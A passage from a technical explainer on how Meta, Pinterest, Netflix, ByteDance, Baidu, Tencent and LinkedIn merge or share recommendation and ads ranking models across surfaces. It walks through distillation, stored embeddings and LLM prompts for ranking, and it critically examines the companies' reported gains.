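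A merged group has all the features of the models in it. In one test this came to about 12,000 features, of which the live model could use about 2,000. Choosing features by their average importance could discard those that matter only to one small surface. In its first round, Lattice passes over a feature only if another feature is at least as important for every objective. Suppose feature 1 has an importance of 0.9 for clicks and 0.1 for purchases, feature 2 has 0.2 and 0.8, and feature 3 has 0.1 and 0.7. Lattice selects features 1 and 2, although feature 2 matters little for clicks. It passes over feature 3 because feature 2 is more important for both objectives. It then repeats the procedure with the remaining features until it fills the quota. Compared with a standard method based on weighted losses, this reduced prediction loss by between 0.06 and 0.5 per cent across ten models. Luo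 and colleagues consider an improvement of 0.01 per cent significant at Meta's scale.

### Purchases that arrive late

Merging ads data also combines labels that arrive after different delays. An advertiser chooses an *attribution window*, the period after someone sees an ad during which a purchase counts as a result of it. Suppose a person sees an ad at noon and buys the product at 6 p.m. With a 90-minute window, the example is ready for training at 1:30 p.m., but it is wrongly labeled as no purchase. With a one-day window, the label is correct, but the example is a day old when the model trains on it.

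Companies have usually trained one model for each window, or retrained a single model as each window closes. Both methods multiply the computation needed for training, and retraining can give the network contradictory labels for the same example. Luo and colleagues instead assign each showing of an ad to one window at random. The network has a head for each window, and every example trains the shared backbone and the head for its window. Live requests use only the head for the longest window, which has learned from the most complete labels, while the backbone has also learned from fresher data.

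The engineers tested this for a month with windows of 90 minutes and one day. The mixed model beat a model trained only on one-day labels on every date they evaluated, whereas a model trained only on 90-minute labels was consistently about 1 per cent worse. Adding a seven-day window brought a further, smaller gain.

### Two surfaces in one Lattice network

A Lattice network converts all its inputs into embeddings of the same size, whether they are categories, numbers or event sequences. Its backbone alternates between transformer layers, which process the sequences, and layers that combine the results with the other inputs. If two domains still conflict, the engineers give each domain its own copy of some backbone weights. They also add an auxiliary loss:

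auxiliary loss = 1 − Cov(X, Y) / (σ(X) σ(Y))

X is the true labels in a batch of examples from all domains, and Y is the model's predictions. Cov is their covariance and the σ terms are their standard deviations, so the fraction is the correlation between labels and predictions. The loss is 0 if the two are perfectly correlated across the batch and 1 if they are uncorrelated. Luo and colleagues use it to keep the model from becoming overconfident in domains with plenty of data and underconfident in those with little.

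They tested the merger on click prediction for two surfaces, which they call A and B. A positive number in the table means a lower loss than with separate models.

| Version of the merged model | Surface A | Surface B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | −0.15% | +0.36% |
| Pooled data and auxiliary loss | +0.13% | +0.46% |

Pooling alone helped B but hurt A, while adding the auxiliary loss produced a gain for both. A's gain is better evidence for merging than B's. Judging by the published figures, A's network stayed about the same size, while B's went from 12 billion operations per example to about 21 billion. A larger network would probably have helped B even without A's data.

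Luo and colleagues also report that merging cut computation by a factor of 1.5. This seems to compare the merged network with the two old networks added together, at 20 billion and 12 billion operations. But if each example comes from only one surface, the old system never had to run both networks on it, and an example from B now takes more computation than before. Merging saves computation only when the old system would have run several models on the same person and ad, for instance to predict both clicks and purchases. Memory hardly changed, with the number of parameters falling by a factor of only 1.04, because most of them are in embedding tables whose size depends on the number of features.

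### How Lattice reaches live requests, and what it gained

Lattice lets a small model use its teacher's output when serving live requests as well as during training, whereas ordinary distillation uses the teacher only in training. Background jobs run the teacher on the ads most relevant to each user and store its final-layer embeddings, which the small model reads as extra inputs. The embeddings expire after a few hours, but they remain useful until then because a person's interests usually change little in that time. If an embedding is missing or too old, the small model gets zeros in its place, and the pair of user and ad joins a queue for the teacher to process.

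In a test on click prediction, ordinary distillation lowered the small model's loss by 0.12 per cent. With stored embeddings available for 60 per cent of requests, a share Luo and colleagues call typical, the loss fell by 0.24 per cent. It would have fallen by 0.43 per cent with embeddings available for every request, so missing or expired entries remove almost half of the possible gain.

Meta compared Lattice on live traffic with its previous system of separate models. Luo and colleagues report a 10 per cent gain in "revenue-driving top-line metrics", which they do not name. They also report 11.5 per cent higher ads quality, up to 6 per cent more conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) and a 20 per cent saving in computing capacity. The paper's abstract calls the second figure an improvement in user satisfaction. They divide the revenue gain among the parts of the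 system as follows:

| Part of Lattice | Share of the revenue gain |
|---|---|
| Grouping of domains and objectives | 36% |
| Network design | 23% |
| Transfer from teachers to small models | 17% |
| Choice of features | 13% |
| Mixing of attribution windows | 11% |

By this breakdown, grouping accounted for about 3.6 of the 10 percentage points. Meta could have gained some of the rest without merging any models, since a better network or a better teacher also helps a model that serves one surface. The capacity saving is easier to connect to merging, because Luo and colleagues attribute all of it to having fewer models and sharing computation among them.

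Meta has been merging its ads models. When it announced Lattice, Meta (2023) said it had previously trained and served hundreds of ads models separately. In *2026* (2026), a post about its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Meta said it had moved Facebook Stories and other surfaces into the overall Facebook ads model. Together with back-end improvements, this raised ads quality, which Meta defines as how relevant, useful and enjoyable the ads are, by 12 per cent. The effect of the merger alone is unknown. In the same quarter, Meta launched one new live model for Instagram's feed, Stories and Reels, and conversion rates rose by 3 per cent.

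Meta also expects to merge more models in 2026 than in the previous two years combined, according to PPC Land's (2026) report on the results. Neither the post nor the report gives the number of ads models Meta has removed since 2023, so it is hard to tell how big a step this is.

### Nine ads models become one at Pinterest

Pinterest has published more detailed live results for an earlier stage of ads ranking. A lightweight ranker between retrieval and the final ranker has to score millions of ads or more. It computes one embedding for the request and one for each ad, and scores the ad by the product of the two. *MTMD* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such model replaced nine.

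The network has a block of experts for each of three surfaces (home feed, search and related items) on the request side, and one for each of two types of ad (standard and shopping) on the ad side. Some experts within a block handle a single prediction, such as whether the user will click, or click and stay for more than 30 seconds. Others learn what the predictions, surfaces or ad types have in common. A gate sets the weight of each expert's output. Only the block for the request's surface has to run, so search's experts add no computation to a home feed request.

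The domains also have different features. A shopping ad, for instance, has some that a standard ad lacks, and simply merging the domains' data fills the gaps with default values. Yang and colleagues add a module that learns how important each feature is in each domain. In offline tests, it improved the error measure by 3.86 per cent, more than any other component they removed. The lightweight ranker is trained on the scores of the heavier ranker that comes next, not on users' actions, so it learns to pass on the ads that the next stage would choose.

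Offline, the merged model's error was 12 to 36 per cent lower than that of the old models, each trained on data from a single slice of the ads. In the live A/B test, people clicked on 2.41 per cent more of the ads they saw, and clicks that led to visits of more than 30 seconds rose by 3.06 per cent per ad shown. Advertisers paid 1.96 per cent less per click. Pinterest gave both groups the same advertising budget so that the new system could not benefit by drawing money away from the old one. As a result, the test does not show whether revenue changed.

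Yang and colleagues say that all three surfaces gained. On the home feed, the click rate rose by 3.62 per cent and the cost per click fell by 2.95 per cent. For search and related items, the paper prints identical results on all six measures, which is probably a copying error, so at least one of those surfaces lacks a reliable figure. A later change had uneven effects. The engineers rewrote the chance of a long click as

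P(long click) = P(click) × P(long click | click)

so that training on long clicks would also improve the prediction of clicks. On the home feed, the click rate rose by a further 0.61 per cent and people hid 2.81 per cent fewer ads. In search, the click rate fell by 0.18 per cent and people hid 4.37 per cent more. Some of these differences may be noise, but they fit the seesaw pattern that the survey describes, in which one task improves at another's cost.

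The new model also had a better design than the old ones, which were plain feed-forward networks. Yang and colleagues did not train the new design separately on each slice of the data, so their results support replacing the nine models but do not show how much of the gain came from pooling.

### Where merging raised costs

Pinterest is also merging the models that predict how likely people are to engage with an ad. It had three, for the home feed, search and related items, which began with a similar design but diverged in their features and training. sysdesign-wiki's *Unifying Ads Engagement Modeling Across Pinterest Surfaces* (2026), a summary of a post by Pinterest's engineers, reports that as a result, engineers had to test each idea three times, and settings that worked on one surface did not carry over to the others.

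Zhan and colleagues began by combining all the features, modules and training data of the three models. Predictions improved in offline tests, but the network needed much more computing to train and run. They therefore started with the home feed and search, which had similar computing needs, and postponed related items, which needed far more. They had not yet added related items when they published their account, so the live model covered two of the three planned surfaces.

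Some of their findings favour merging. They had tried a mixture of experts on the home feed alone and a transformer for long event sequences on search alone, but neither had produced consistent gains at an acceptable cost. The two components did better together, and at a more reasonable cost, in a merged model trained on data from both surfaces, possibly because the gates have more to separate when people behave differently on each surface.

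Sharing everything also made it harder for the engineers to improve one surface at a time, so they gave each surface its own branch of the network and exported a separate version of the trained model for each. The surfaces are trained together, but a search request does not use the home feed's branch. Each surface keeps much of the independence it had under the old models, so the company uses the merged model more as a shared way to learn about users than as a single system that chooses what to show them.

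Zhan and colleagues also warn that merging alone does not reduce spending on infrastructure, which depends on traffic and on the computation per request. A search request still needs its own calculation, and the first merged versions were slower because they were larger. The engineers recovered speed by compressing the transformer's output before the later layers, and by fetching each user's embeddings once and reusing them for every ad in a batch. Meta's 20 per cent saving is compatible with this warning, because one run of a Lattice network can produce several predictions that used to require separate models.

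### Search and recommendation at Netflix

The idea of training search and recommendation together is older than these systems. In *Joint Modeling and Optimization of Search and Recommendation* (2018), Hamed Zamani and Bruce Croft argued that both try to get people the information they need at the right time, and that data from each could improve what a model learns about items. In their tests with simple networks, joint models did substantially better than separate ones.

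Netflix's UniCoRn applies this idea with a task label in place of surface heads. The model takes five inputs describing the situation (user, query, country, source title and task) and predicts the probability that the person will engage with a given title. A search has no source title, so the engineers enter a null value. A "more like this" request has no query, so Bhattacharya and colleagues use words from the source title's name instead. Typing a film's name and opening its page then produce similar inputs, so the model can apply what it learns from one task to the other. The task label allows it to treat the two differently where necessary.

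Merging also made it easier to personalise search, which had been less tailored to the individual than recommendation. However, a model that relies too heavily on a person's taste may show favourite titles instead of what the person searched for. Personalisation also takes more computation, because Netflix updates search results with every keystroke and can reuse a stored answer only for users who get the same results. The engineers first sorted users into clusters that could share stored results, then fed the model the outputs of a separate recommender, and finally built in a pretrained model of users and titles and fine-tuned it along with the rest.

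Fully personalising UniCoRn improved its offline results by 7 per cent for search and 10 per cent for recommendation, compared with a version that was not personalised. These figures do not measure the gain from merging search and recommendation, but they suggest that the shared network matters partly because it gives search access to methods that recommendation teams had already developed.

### One design, three sets of training data

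*UNIQUE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has served three feeds in Baidu's mobile app since early 2026. They are a homepage feed of news, posts and videos, a two-column discovery page, and a full-screen feed of short videos. All three use the same network architecture, but each has its own input features and training data. Each feed therefore appears to have its own trained network, so a pattern learned from the homepage would not improve predictions for short videos.

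UNIQUE unifies retrieval and ranking. The system assigns every item to one of 16,384 codes, with similar items under the same code. For each request, the network predicts which codes the person's next item is likely to have, and the system collects the items under the 100 most likely codes. The same network then predicts clicks, watch time and other outcomes for the best of these candidates, and a formula that can differ between feeds combines the predictions into a score.

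In a one-week A/B test against Baidu's previous retrieval system, total watch time rose by 0.96 per cent and user retention by 0.70 per cent. Watch time rose most among new users, by 1.44 per cent, and least among people who used the app fewer than two days a week, by 0.29 per cent. UNIQUE supplied 22.5 per cent of the candidates that went on to later stages, and other retrieval methods supplied the rest. Liu and colleagues say that the common architecture is easier to maintain than a separate model design for each feed. Netflix and Pinterest sought the same benefit by merging their models. Baidu gets it without exposing one feed to another's gradients, but a feed with little data can't learn from a larger one.

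## How a model too large to serve reaches each surface

A merged model can be larger than any of the rankers it replaces, but it still has to score items while a person waits. *External Large Foundation Model* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ad systems at Meta that score between about 100 and 100,000 ads per request, depending on the stage. In one of the paper's experiments, the large shared model needed about 60 billion operations per training example, compared with 1.8 billion for the rankers that handle live requests. Using the large model for every request would take roughly thirty times as much computation.

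The largest model therefore often does not rank items itself. Its knowledge can reach a surface as stored embeddings, as a component of the surface's own ranker, as a fine-tuned copy, or through distillation, in which a small ranker is trained to reproduce the large model's predictions. Meta has also begun sending selected requests directly to a very large model.

### Netflix's three routes

In a November 2025 post, Netflix engineers described three ways their applications use the company's foundation model. ARTiBA's *Netflix's LLM-Inspired Recommendation Foundation Model at Scale* lists the post among Netflix's main disclosures on the subject, and ZenML's *Integrating Foundation Models into Production Personalization Systems* (2025) summarises the three approaches.

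Using stored embeddings takes the least compute at serving time. Netflix pretrains its model from scratch every month and fine-tunes it every day on the latest data, which also adds newly launched titles. A batch job then produces an embedding for each title and one for each member profile, the latter taken from the model's internal state after the person's last event. Other teams fetch these embeddings from a central store and use them as extra inputs to their own rankers.

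Each monthly training run starts from random weights, so the embeddings come out with different coordinates. Suppose a person and a film both have the embedding (1, 0) in March and (0, 1) in April. They match equally well in both months, but a ranker that learned in March to rely on the first number gets 0 instead of 1 in April. Netflix therefore maps each day's embeddings into one common space.

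Stored embeddings also miss whatever a person has done since the last batch job. Xu and colleagues found that such a delay harms predictions of short-term viewing much more than predictions of long-term taste, so stored embeddings probably suit surfaces that depend on lasting tastes better than those that respond to the current session. Netflix has built a faster system that updates embeddings during a session, but it cannot handle very large models.

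A team can make the foundation model a *subgraph* of its ranker, a network inside a larger one, where better predictions justify the extra work and latency. The subgraph processes the person's events at request time, which removes the delay, and the team can fine-tune it together with the rest of the ranker. But the team has to generate all the foundation model's inputs, and its ranker becomes larger and slower. Netflix limits the extra time by running the subgraph once per request and reusing the result for every title, much as Pinterest does with PinFM. Netflix is also working on a smaller, distilled version.

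The third route is to fine-tune a copy of the model on one surface's data and use it to make recommendations there. The "Trending now" row, for instance, may benefit from giving recent viewing of trending titles more weight than older viewing. A team can freeze some layers or add output heads with its own objectives, and a new application gets a usable model without months of work on features. But every copy is another model to maintain and keep fast, and Netflix built the foundation model to reduce that burden.

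ZenML points out that Netflix gave no A/B results and no figures for accuracy, cost or response time on any route. The trade-offs are plausible, but their size is unknown.

### Running the user model ahead of the request

*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system based on stored embeddings. A large model processes a person's history without any candidate ad and compresses thousands of events into 2,048 numbers. It uses more than 45 times as much computation on the history as the live ranker does. The model runs after a valuable event, usually a conversion, and saves its output. At the next request, the live ranker combines the saved numbers with the ads' features and a shorter history of about 400 events for each type of activity.

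Xiong and colleagues measure how much of an improvement survives this journey:

transfer ratio = improvement in the live ranker / improvement in the large model

They measure improvement by the fall in *normalized entropy*, the prediction loss divided by the loss of a model that always predicts the average rate. In one test, a better large model cut its own normalized entropy by 0.14 per cent and the live ranker's by 0.07 per cent, so 50 per cent of the improvement carried over. They say such systems usually carry over 25 to 30 per cent, because the saved numbers are out of date, the live ranker is small, and a short summary cannot hold everything in a long history.

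The summary also has to work for every ad the person might see. A tent the person looked at two years ago is relevant to an ad for hiking boots, but a general summary may leave it out. Xiong and colleagues found evidence of this problem. Using more computation on longer histories improved the large model only about 40 per cent as much as it improved the live ranker, which can compare each past event with the ad.

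In several large A/B tests, the system raised conversions on Facebook Feed and Reels by 4.3 per cent, with no measurable change in 99th-percentile latency. This figure reflects the combined effect of the stored embeddings and the new, compact sequence module in the live ranker, so the large model's share is unknown. Xiong and colleagues also do not report the tests' length or margin of error.

*LFM4Ads* (2025) describes a similar system at Tencent, where smaller models fetch stored representations from a shared 4-terabyte ads model. In live tests, using these representations raised gross merchandise volume, the value of goods sold, by 0.42 per cent in the click model for Weixin Moments, a social feed, by 2.53 per cent in the conversion model for the same feed, and by 1.75 per cent in the stage that matches ads to searches. The gain can therefore vary as much between two predictions on one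 surface as between surfaces.

### Storing the whole history

At ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, *SepLRM* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) splits a large ranker into two parts. A shared *encoder* processes a person's history, up to 10,000 events in the paper's tests, and stores one embedding for each event rather than only a summary. Each surface or ranking stage has its own model with a *decoder*, which compares a candidate with all the stored events and picks out the relevant ones. The encoder can run while the system is still retrieving candidates, so it need not add to the response time.

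The drawback is that a full history takes about 10 megabytes to store, at 512 numbers per event and two bytes per number. It contains 2,500 times as many numbers as LLaTTE's embedding. Keeping one history per user instead of one for every training example can cut storage to 1.3 per cent, and this version retained 92 per cent of the gain from long histories. The stored history may lack the latest events, so each surface's model processes those with a small encoder of its own.

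Chen and colleagues compared the full version with a single network of the same design, trained end to end. The two predicted equally well on Douyin shopping data, a transfer rate of 100 per cent. A model built on LLaTTE's principle kept about 89 per cent of the gain. That figure is compatible with Meta's 50 per cent because ByteDance measures the gain over a model with no long history, while Meta measures how much of an upgrade to the large model reaches the ranker.

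One set of stored histories also improved other models. An encoder trained for ranking in Douyin's shop raised the *AUC* of an earlier ranking stage by 0.0070 and that of the ranker for a separate shopping-mall page by 0.0010. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and ByteDance treats a gain of 0.0001 as meaningful.

The live tests compared SepLRM with ByteDance's existing production models:

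| Test | Traffic and length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ads across several apps | 20%, nine days | Advertiser value +2.11% |
| Douyin shopping, short videos | 30%, 14 days | Sales value per user +4.81% |
| Douyin shopping, live streams | 30%, 14 days | Sales value per user +0.35% |

These gains come from longer histories and larger networks as well as from sharing. The benefit of sharing itself is mainly lower cost. If E is the cost of an encoder, D the cost of a decoder, S the cost of storing and moving the histories, and J the number of models, then

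cost of separate models = J × (E + D)

cost with a shared encoder = E + (J + 1) × D + S

The shared model needs the extra decoder for its own training. Suppose E is 9, D is 1 and S is 1. With 30 models, the total is 300 for separate networks and 41 for the shared design. With a single model, the totals are 10 and 12, so the shared design is worthwhile only when several surfaces use it.

Chen and colleagues define return on investment as the gain over a baseline divided by the added cost. SepLRM's return was 8.62 times that of matching end-to-end models in advertising and 2.62 times in Douyin shopping. They do not publish the costs behind the live ratios. The comparison also assumes that ByteDance would otherwise have given every application its own full-size model. If it would have kept most of its rankers small, the ratios overstate the savings.

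### Learning from a teacher's predictions

Stored embeddings require at least a lookup during each request, whereas distillation adds no work then because the teacher runs only while the small model, or student, is training. The title of the paper by Liang and colleagues refers to serving trillions of parameters, but the teacher in their system is never run for a live request.

The large teacher model makes its predictions while the system waits to label training examples. After someone sees an ad, the system waits 5 to 90 minutes for a click, or a day for a purchase, so the teacher can take several seconds to make a prediction. The teacher also needs to score only the ads in the training data, a tiny fraction of those the live system ranks. It trains on the combined data of many student models, so the company pays for one teacher instead of one per surface.

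The student then minimises a sum of two losses:

loss = H(y, p) + α H(q, p), with H(t, p) = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

Here p is the student's prediction, y is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not, q is the teacher's prediction, and α sets the teacher's influence. The slope of this loss with respect to the student's log-odds is (p − y) + α(p − q). Training lowers the prediction when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative.

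Suppose two people saw an ad and neither clicked. The teacher predicted click probabilities of 0.2 per cent and 8 per cent, the student predicts 3 per cent for both, and α is 1. The slopes are +0.058 and −0.020, so training lowers the student's first prediction and slightly raises its second. The labels alone would have lowered both by the same amount, because they don't show that the second person was more likely to click.

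Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Rec-Distill* that the teacher's predictions can supplement the labels but cannot replace them. In a test at ByteDance, a student trained only on the teacher's predictions improved its AUC by 0.03 per cent, compared with 0.36 per cent when the labels were included.

### Teacher bias, delay and small students

A student copies its teacher's errors too. The loss above is smallest when the student predicts a weighted average of the true rate and the teacher's estimate:

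p = (true rate + α q) / (1 + α)

In the earlier example, people click on 1 per cent of the ads in a feed, but a model trained on pooled data predicts 1.4 per cent. If that model is the teacher and α is 1, the feed's student will settle at 1.2 per cent, a fifth too high, and more training data will not correct the error.

Liang and colleagues avoid this by adding an *auxiliary head*. The head that serves live requests learns only from true labels, and the auxiliary head learns from the teacher. Both heads train the student's backbone, so the teacher still influences what the network learns about people and ads. Liang and colleagues prove that this reduces the bias for a simple linear network. In a public test on Taobao ads, one student's AUC was 0.5389 without a teacher, 0.5408 with ordinary distillation and 0.5449 with the auxiliary head. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the teachers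 in the public tests were only modestly larger than the students, so these results are little evidence of how well the method would work with a teacher of trillions of parameters.

ByteDance's student models have two similar branches. In the same series of tests, they gained 0.44 per cent in AUC, against 0.36 per cent with a single branch. The separation also lets the branch that answers live requests keep learning from labels if the teacher's predictions are late or faulty.

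The teacher's delay is harder to remove. Meta's teacher makes predictions for each batch of data after training only on earlier ones, so it is slightly behind the student. Liang and colleagues add a *student adapter*, a small network that learns from the newest labels how to correct the teacher's predictions. On Meta's data this cut the student's normalized entropy by a further 0.08 per cent, and they regard 0.02 per cent as significant. When they stopped updating a teacher in a public test, however, its benefit to the student shrank from day to day, with or without the adapter.

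ByteDance shortens the delay by saving the teacher's predictions as the teacher trains. The system records each prediction before the teacher trains on that example, because afterwards the teacher might reproduce the answer it was trained on.

Another limitation is that many systems distil only from items people saw, according to *Gryphon-v2* (2026), which describes a recommender that replaces a whole ranking pipeline with one model. The student gets no guidance on the many candidates people never saw, although it has to score them too.

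The student's size also limits what it can absorb. Ding and colleagues measure the share of the teacher's advantage that reaches the student, which they call transferability:

transferability = (distilled student − plain student) / (teacher − plain student)

A student model with 1 billion parameters kept 73 per cent of the advantage of a teacher with 7 billion, not counting embedding tables. Students with 376 million and 184 million parameters kept 65 and 48 per cent respectively. When the teacher was enlarged to 24 billion parameters, the 1-billion student kept 65 per cent, so the larger teacher's advantage must be at least 12 per cent greater before the student gains anything from it. In three of ByteDance's products, including ads and live streaming, students kept between 45 and 64 per cent.

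Small students can still benefit more in absolute terms because their predictions have more room for improvement. In Meta's offline tests, a teacher with 3.2 trillion parameters improved normalized entropy by 0.11 to 0.25 per cent at three stages of ad selection, with larger gains at the earlier stages. Liang and colleagues give no live-test results for clicks or conversions.

### GEM and its hundreds of students

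Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), launched in 2025, combines several of these routes. Meta says in an engineering post that the model trains on people's reactions to both ads and organic content, with histories of up to thousands of events. How a person responds to ordinary posts can therefore affect which ads they see, and data on Instagram video ads can improve predictions for Facebook's feed.

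Meta transfers what GEM has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve live requests. It transfers directly to major models that cover the same kind of data as GEM. For others, it transfers first to a foundation model for one domain, then from that model to the smaller models in that domain. Meta uses distillation with the student adapter, shares learned representations, and reuses some of GEM's components in the small models.

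Meta claims that this combination is twice as effective as standard distillation, but does not explain in the post how it measured effectiveness. If effectiveness means the share of the teacher's advantage that the student keeps, doubling the 25 to 30 per cent that Xiong and colleagues consider usual for stored embeddings would give 50 to 60 per cent. LLaTTE and Rec-Distill achieved similar shares, so the claim is plausible.

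Meta has reported gains from GEM several times:

- In the second quarter of 2025, GEM raised ad conversions by 5 per cent on Instagram and 3 per cent on Facebook Feed, according to the same post.
- In the fourth quarter, Meta doubled the number of GPUs that train GEM, lengthened the histories and added more organic data from Instagram. It credits these changes with 3.5 per cent more ad clicks on Facebook and over 1 per cent more conversions on Instagram.
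- In October 2026, Meta claimed gains of 18.9 per cent in conversions and 12 per cent in click-through rates across its apps, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*.

Rijo's question about what advertisers can check applies to all of these figures, which are company claims without a published experiment. Meta's posts give no sample size, test length or margin of error. The figures also cover different periods and apps, so they cannot simply be added together. A rise in conversions may include purchases people would have made without the ad, since a model can raise the count by showing ads to people who were already about to buy.

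### Sending selected requests to a larger model

In March 2026, Meta described its Adaptive Ranking Model, a system that lets a very large model rank ads directly. According to Meta, the system chooses a model for each request based on the person's context and intent. The largest models have about a trillion parameters and respond in roughly 100 milliseconds.

Most of the compute saving comes from processing the person's history only once per request, as PinFM does. If processing the history takes U units of compute and scoring one ad takes A, then scoring n ads takes U + n × A units when the history result is reused, compared with n × (U + A) when each pair of person and ad is handled separately.

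Suppose modelling the user takes 100 units of compute and scoring each of 1,000 candidates takes 1. Modelling the user once for all the candidates, instead of once for each, cuts the total from 101,000 units to 1,100. Doubling the compute for the user model would then add only 9 per cent to the total, so engineers can make that model much more elaborate. Much of the full model's size is in embedding tables, which Meta spreads over several GPUs because they no longer fit on one.

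Meta reports, without publishing a supporting experiment, that conversions rose by 3 per cent and click-through rates by 5 per cent "for targeted users" since the system's launch on Instagram in late 2025. The post does not identify the targeted users, but if they are the people whose requests go to the larger models, the effect on Instagram as a whole is smaller. The 3 per cent is probably the same gain that Meta's quarterly results report for a new live model for Instagram's feed, Stories and Reels, since the period and figure match, so it should not count as a second gain.

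### Which model makes the choice

AdExchanger's 2026 article *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs* reports that Andromeda still produces a shortlist of ads and a larger ranking model still picks the winner. Rijo's description of Meta as having folded ad prediction for every surface into one model therefore does not seem to mean that GEM now picks every ad. Meta has also added a second retrieval model, which runs in parallel with Andromeda and predicts relevant ads from the posts and ads a person engages with. Meta credits its ranking improvements with 15.7 per cent more conversions on Facebook in the second quarter, but that figure covers several upgrades.

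The systems in this section differ in which model scores the items for a live request, and in how well their owners have documented the results:

| System | Model that scores items live | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix's foundation model | Each application's own model, or a fine-tuned copy | No figures for the three routes |
| External Large Foundation Model | Small students of one teacher | Offline tests |
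| GEM | Hundreds of smaller models | Company claims |
| LLaTTE | Meta's ads ranker, with a stored user embedding | A/B tests, with few details |
| SepLRM | A separate model for each surface or stage | A/B tests, with traffic shares and lengths |
| Adaptive Ranking Model | A very large model, for selected requests | Company claims |

The Adaptive Ranking Model is the only model of this size that does live scoring, and so far only for ads on one app. Elsewhere, each surface keeps its own ranker and can keep its own objective, but the rankers are no longer independent. Improvements to GEM, and mistakes in what it has learned about people, can reach hundreds of models without any of their teams redesigning anything.

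## Models told which surface they are serving

A network with surface heads needs a new head, and data to train it on, for every new surface. Engineers can instead use the same parameters for every surface and include a description of the surface and task in the input, along with the person's history. Netflix's UniCoRn uses a simple task label for this, and TubiFM uses the endings that Tubi adds to a user story. LinkedIn, Pinterest and Netflix have each built more ambitious versions, though LinkedIn chose a different design for ranking its main feed.

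### One person, two prompts

In the most flexible version, the input is ordinary text. An invented prompt for ranking a feed might look like this:

> Predict whether the member will like the post below. Member: intensive-care nurse in Leeds, eight years' experience. Feed history: liked a post about night-shift staffing; skipped a post about a software launch; commented on a colleague's promotion. New post: a hospital manager describes a trial of the four-day week.

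For the same person's job search, the system would write a different prompt and send it to the same model:

> Predict whether the member will apply for the job below, which matches a search for "ward manager". The member is an intensive-care nurse in Leeds with eight years' experience. They have applied for a senior nursing job in Leeds, viewed one in York and dismissed an agency job. The new job is a permanent ward manager post in Bradford.

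A language model calculates a score for every token that could come next. The ranker needs only the scores for "Yes" and "No":

P(like) = exp(score for Yes) / (exp(score for Yes) + exp(score for No))

If "Yes" scores 1.0 and "No" scores 3.2, the probability of "Yes" is about 10 per cent. The company can put this probability into a value formula, as it would the output of any other ranker.

A *special token*, an extra entry in the model's vocabulary, can identify a surface in far less space than a sentence. Training gives it an embedding that reflects how people behave on that surface. But the token for a new surface has an untrained embedding, so it gives the model no information about that surface. A sentence describing the new surface uses words from the model's earlier training, so the model may handle the surface without further training.

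In either form, the signal has to change how the network uses its other inputs. If it only added a fixed amount to every score on a given surface, the candidates would stay in the same order. In the earlier toy example, having seen an item yesterday should lower its score by 1 in the feed and raise it by 1 in search, and a single shared parameter could not do both. Let s be −1 for the feed and +1 for search, and let x be 1 if the person saw the item yesterday. A network can then learn

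score = (θ + δs) × x

With θ = 0 and δ = 1, the effect is right on both surfaces even if the feed supplies 90 per cent of the examples, because the model no longer has to compromise between them. Transformers can learn interactions like this one but are not guaranteed to, and a surface with few examples contributes little to the training loss.

### How 360Brew puts a career into words

LinkedIn's 360Brew V1.0 is the largest published attempt at the text version. It has 150 billion parameters and handles more than 30 prediction tasks. Sanjabi and Firooz call it a pre-production model. Their team started from Mixtral 8x22B, an open mixture-of-experts language model, and trained it further on LinkedIn's own data, including profiles, job descriptions, posts, connections between members, and three to six months of activity from about 45 million people in the United States.

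The engineers turned all of this into text. A job application, for instance, becomes a statement that the member applied, followed by the job's title, location, company and description. They varied the templates and the wording so that the model would not depend on one way of phrasing the facts. There are no embeddings for individual members or items. The model estimates

P(action on a new item | instruction, profile, past items and the actions taken on them)

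and a person's history works as a set of solved examples. Two members get different predictions because their prompts differ.

After this general training, the team trained the model to follow instructions and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 to 25,000 examples per surface. More examples brought no further gain. The fine-tuning loss has two parts:

loss = w × (error on the whole text) + (1 − w) × (error on the member's actions)

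The engineers set w to 0.01. A small positive value preserves the model's broader ability with text, which it needs for instructions it has not seen before. At w = 0, the model would only classify actions.

A prompt can hold only part of an active member's history, so engineers must choose which events to include. Listing events in chronological order, with fewer of the most common ones, worked best for most tasks. Choosing past items similar to the candidate helped on tasks with varied and subtle behaviour, and keeping only the most important action on each item helped on others. Sanjabi and Firooz present prompt writing as a replacement for slow feature design. It does remove the need to retrain a model after each change, but the engineers still adjust the input for each task. Their sample prompt for job recommendations tells the model to give 30 per cent weight to the fit between profile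 and job and 70 per cent to past activity, but they report no test of whether the model follows such percentages.

### 360Brew on familiar and unfamiliar surfaces

Sanjabi and Firooz compared 360Brew with the production models that LinkedIn's teams had developed over several years. For tasks it was trained on, they tested it on data at least a month newer than its training data and report results comparable to or better than the production models'. With a prompt and no further training, 360Brew also matched or beat the dedicated models on four tasks on four surfaces that were absent from the training data.

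360Brew's advantage over the production model was largest for members with little history, and its accuracy declined more slowly as the test data moved further from the training period. The text format may explain both results. Text eases the cold-start problem because a model can read a job description before anyone has responded to the job.

All of these results come from logged data. Sanjabi and Firooz's stated metric is AUC, which does not measure calibration. The claim to outperform production models is based on an average over tasks, which can hide losses on some of them.

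The team reports that earlier versions trailed the production models on familiar tasks, and that it closed the gap by more than tripling the training data. It trained the model on prompts of up to 16,000 tokens, and accuracy dropped sharply on prompts longer than about 30,000, although the original Mixtral could read 64,000. Changing how the model encodes each token's position, which needs no retraining, removed that drop, but performance still declined beyond 50,000 tokens. The team also found feed data especially noisy, because people's short-term interests change quickly and a click or a like is weak evidence of lasting ones.

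### Finding posts for LinkedIn's feed with a language model

LinkedIn has used a much smaller language model, for a narrower job, in its live feed. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval model for suggested posts, which come from people the member is not connected to. LinkedIn used to collect these from many separate sources, such as posts trending worldwide or in the member's region or industry. It designed the new system to replace those sources with a single search.

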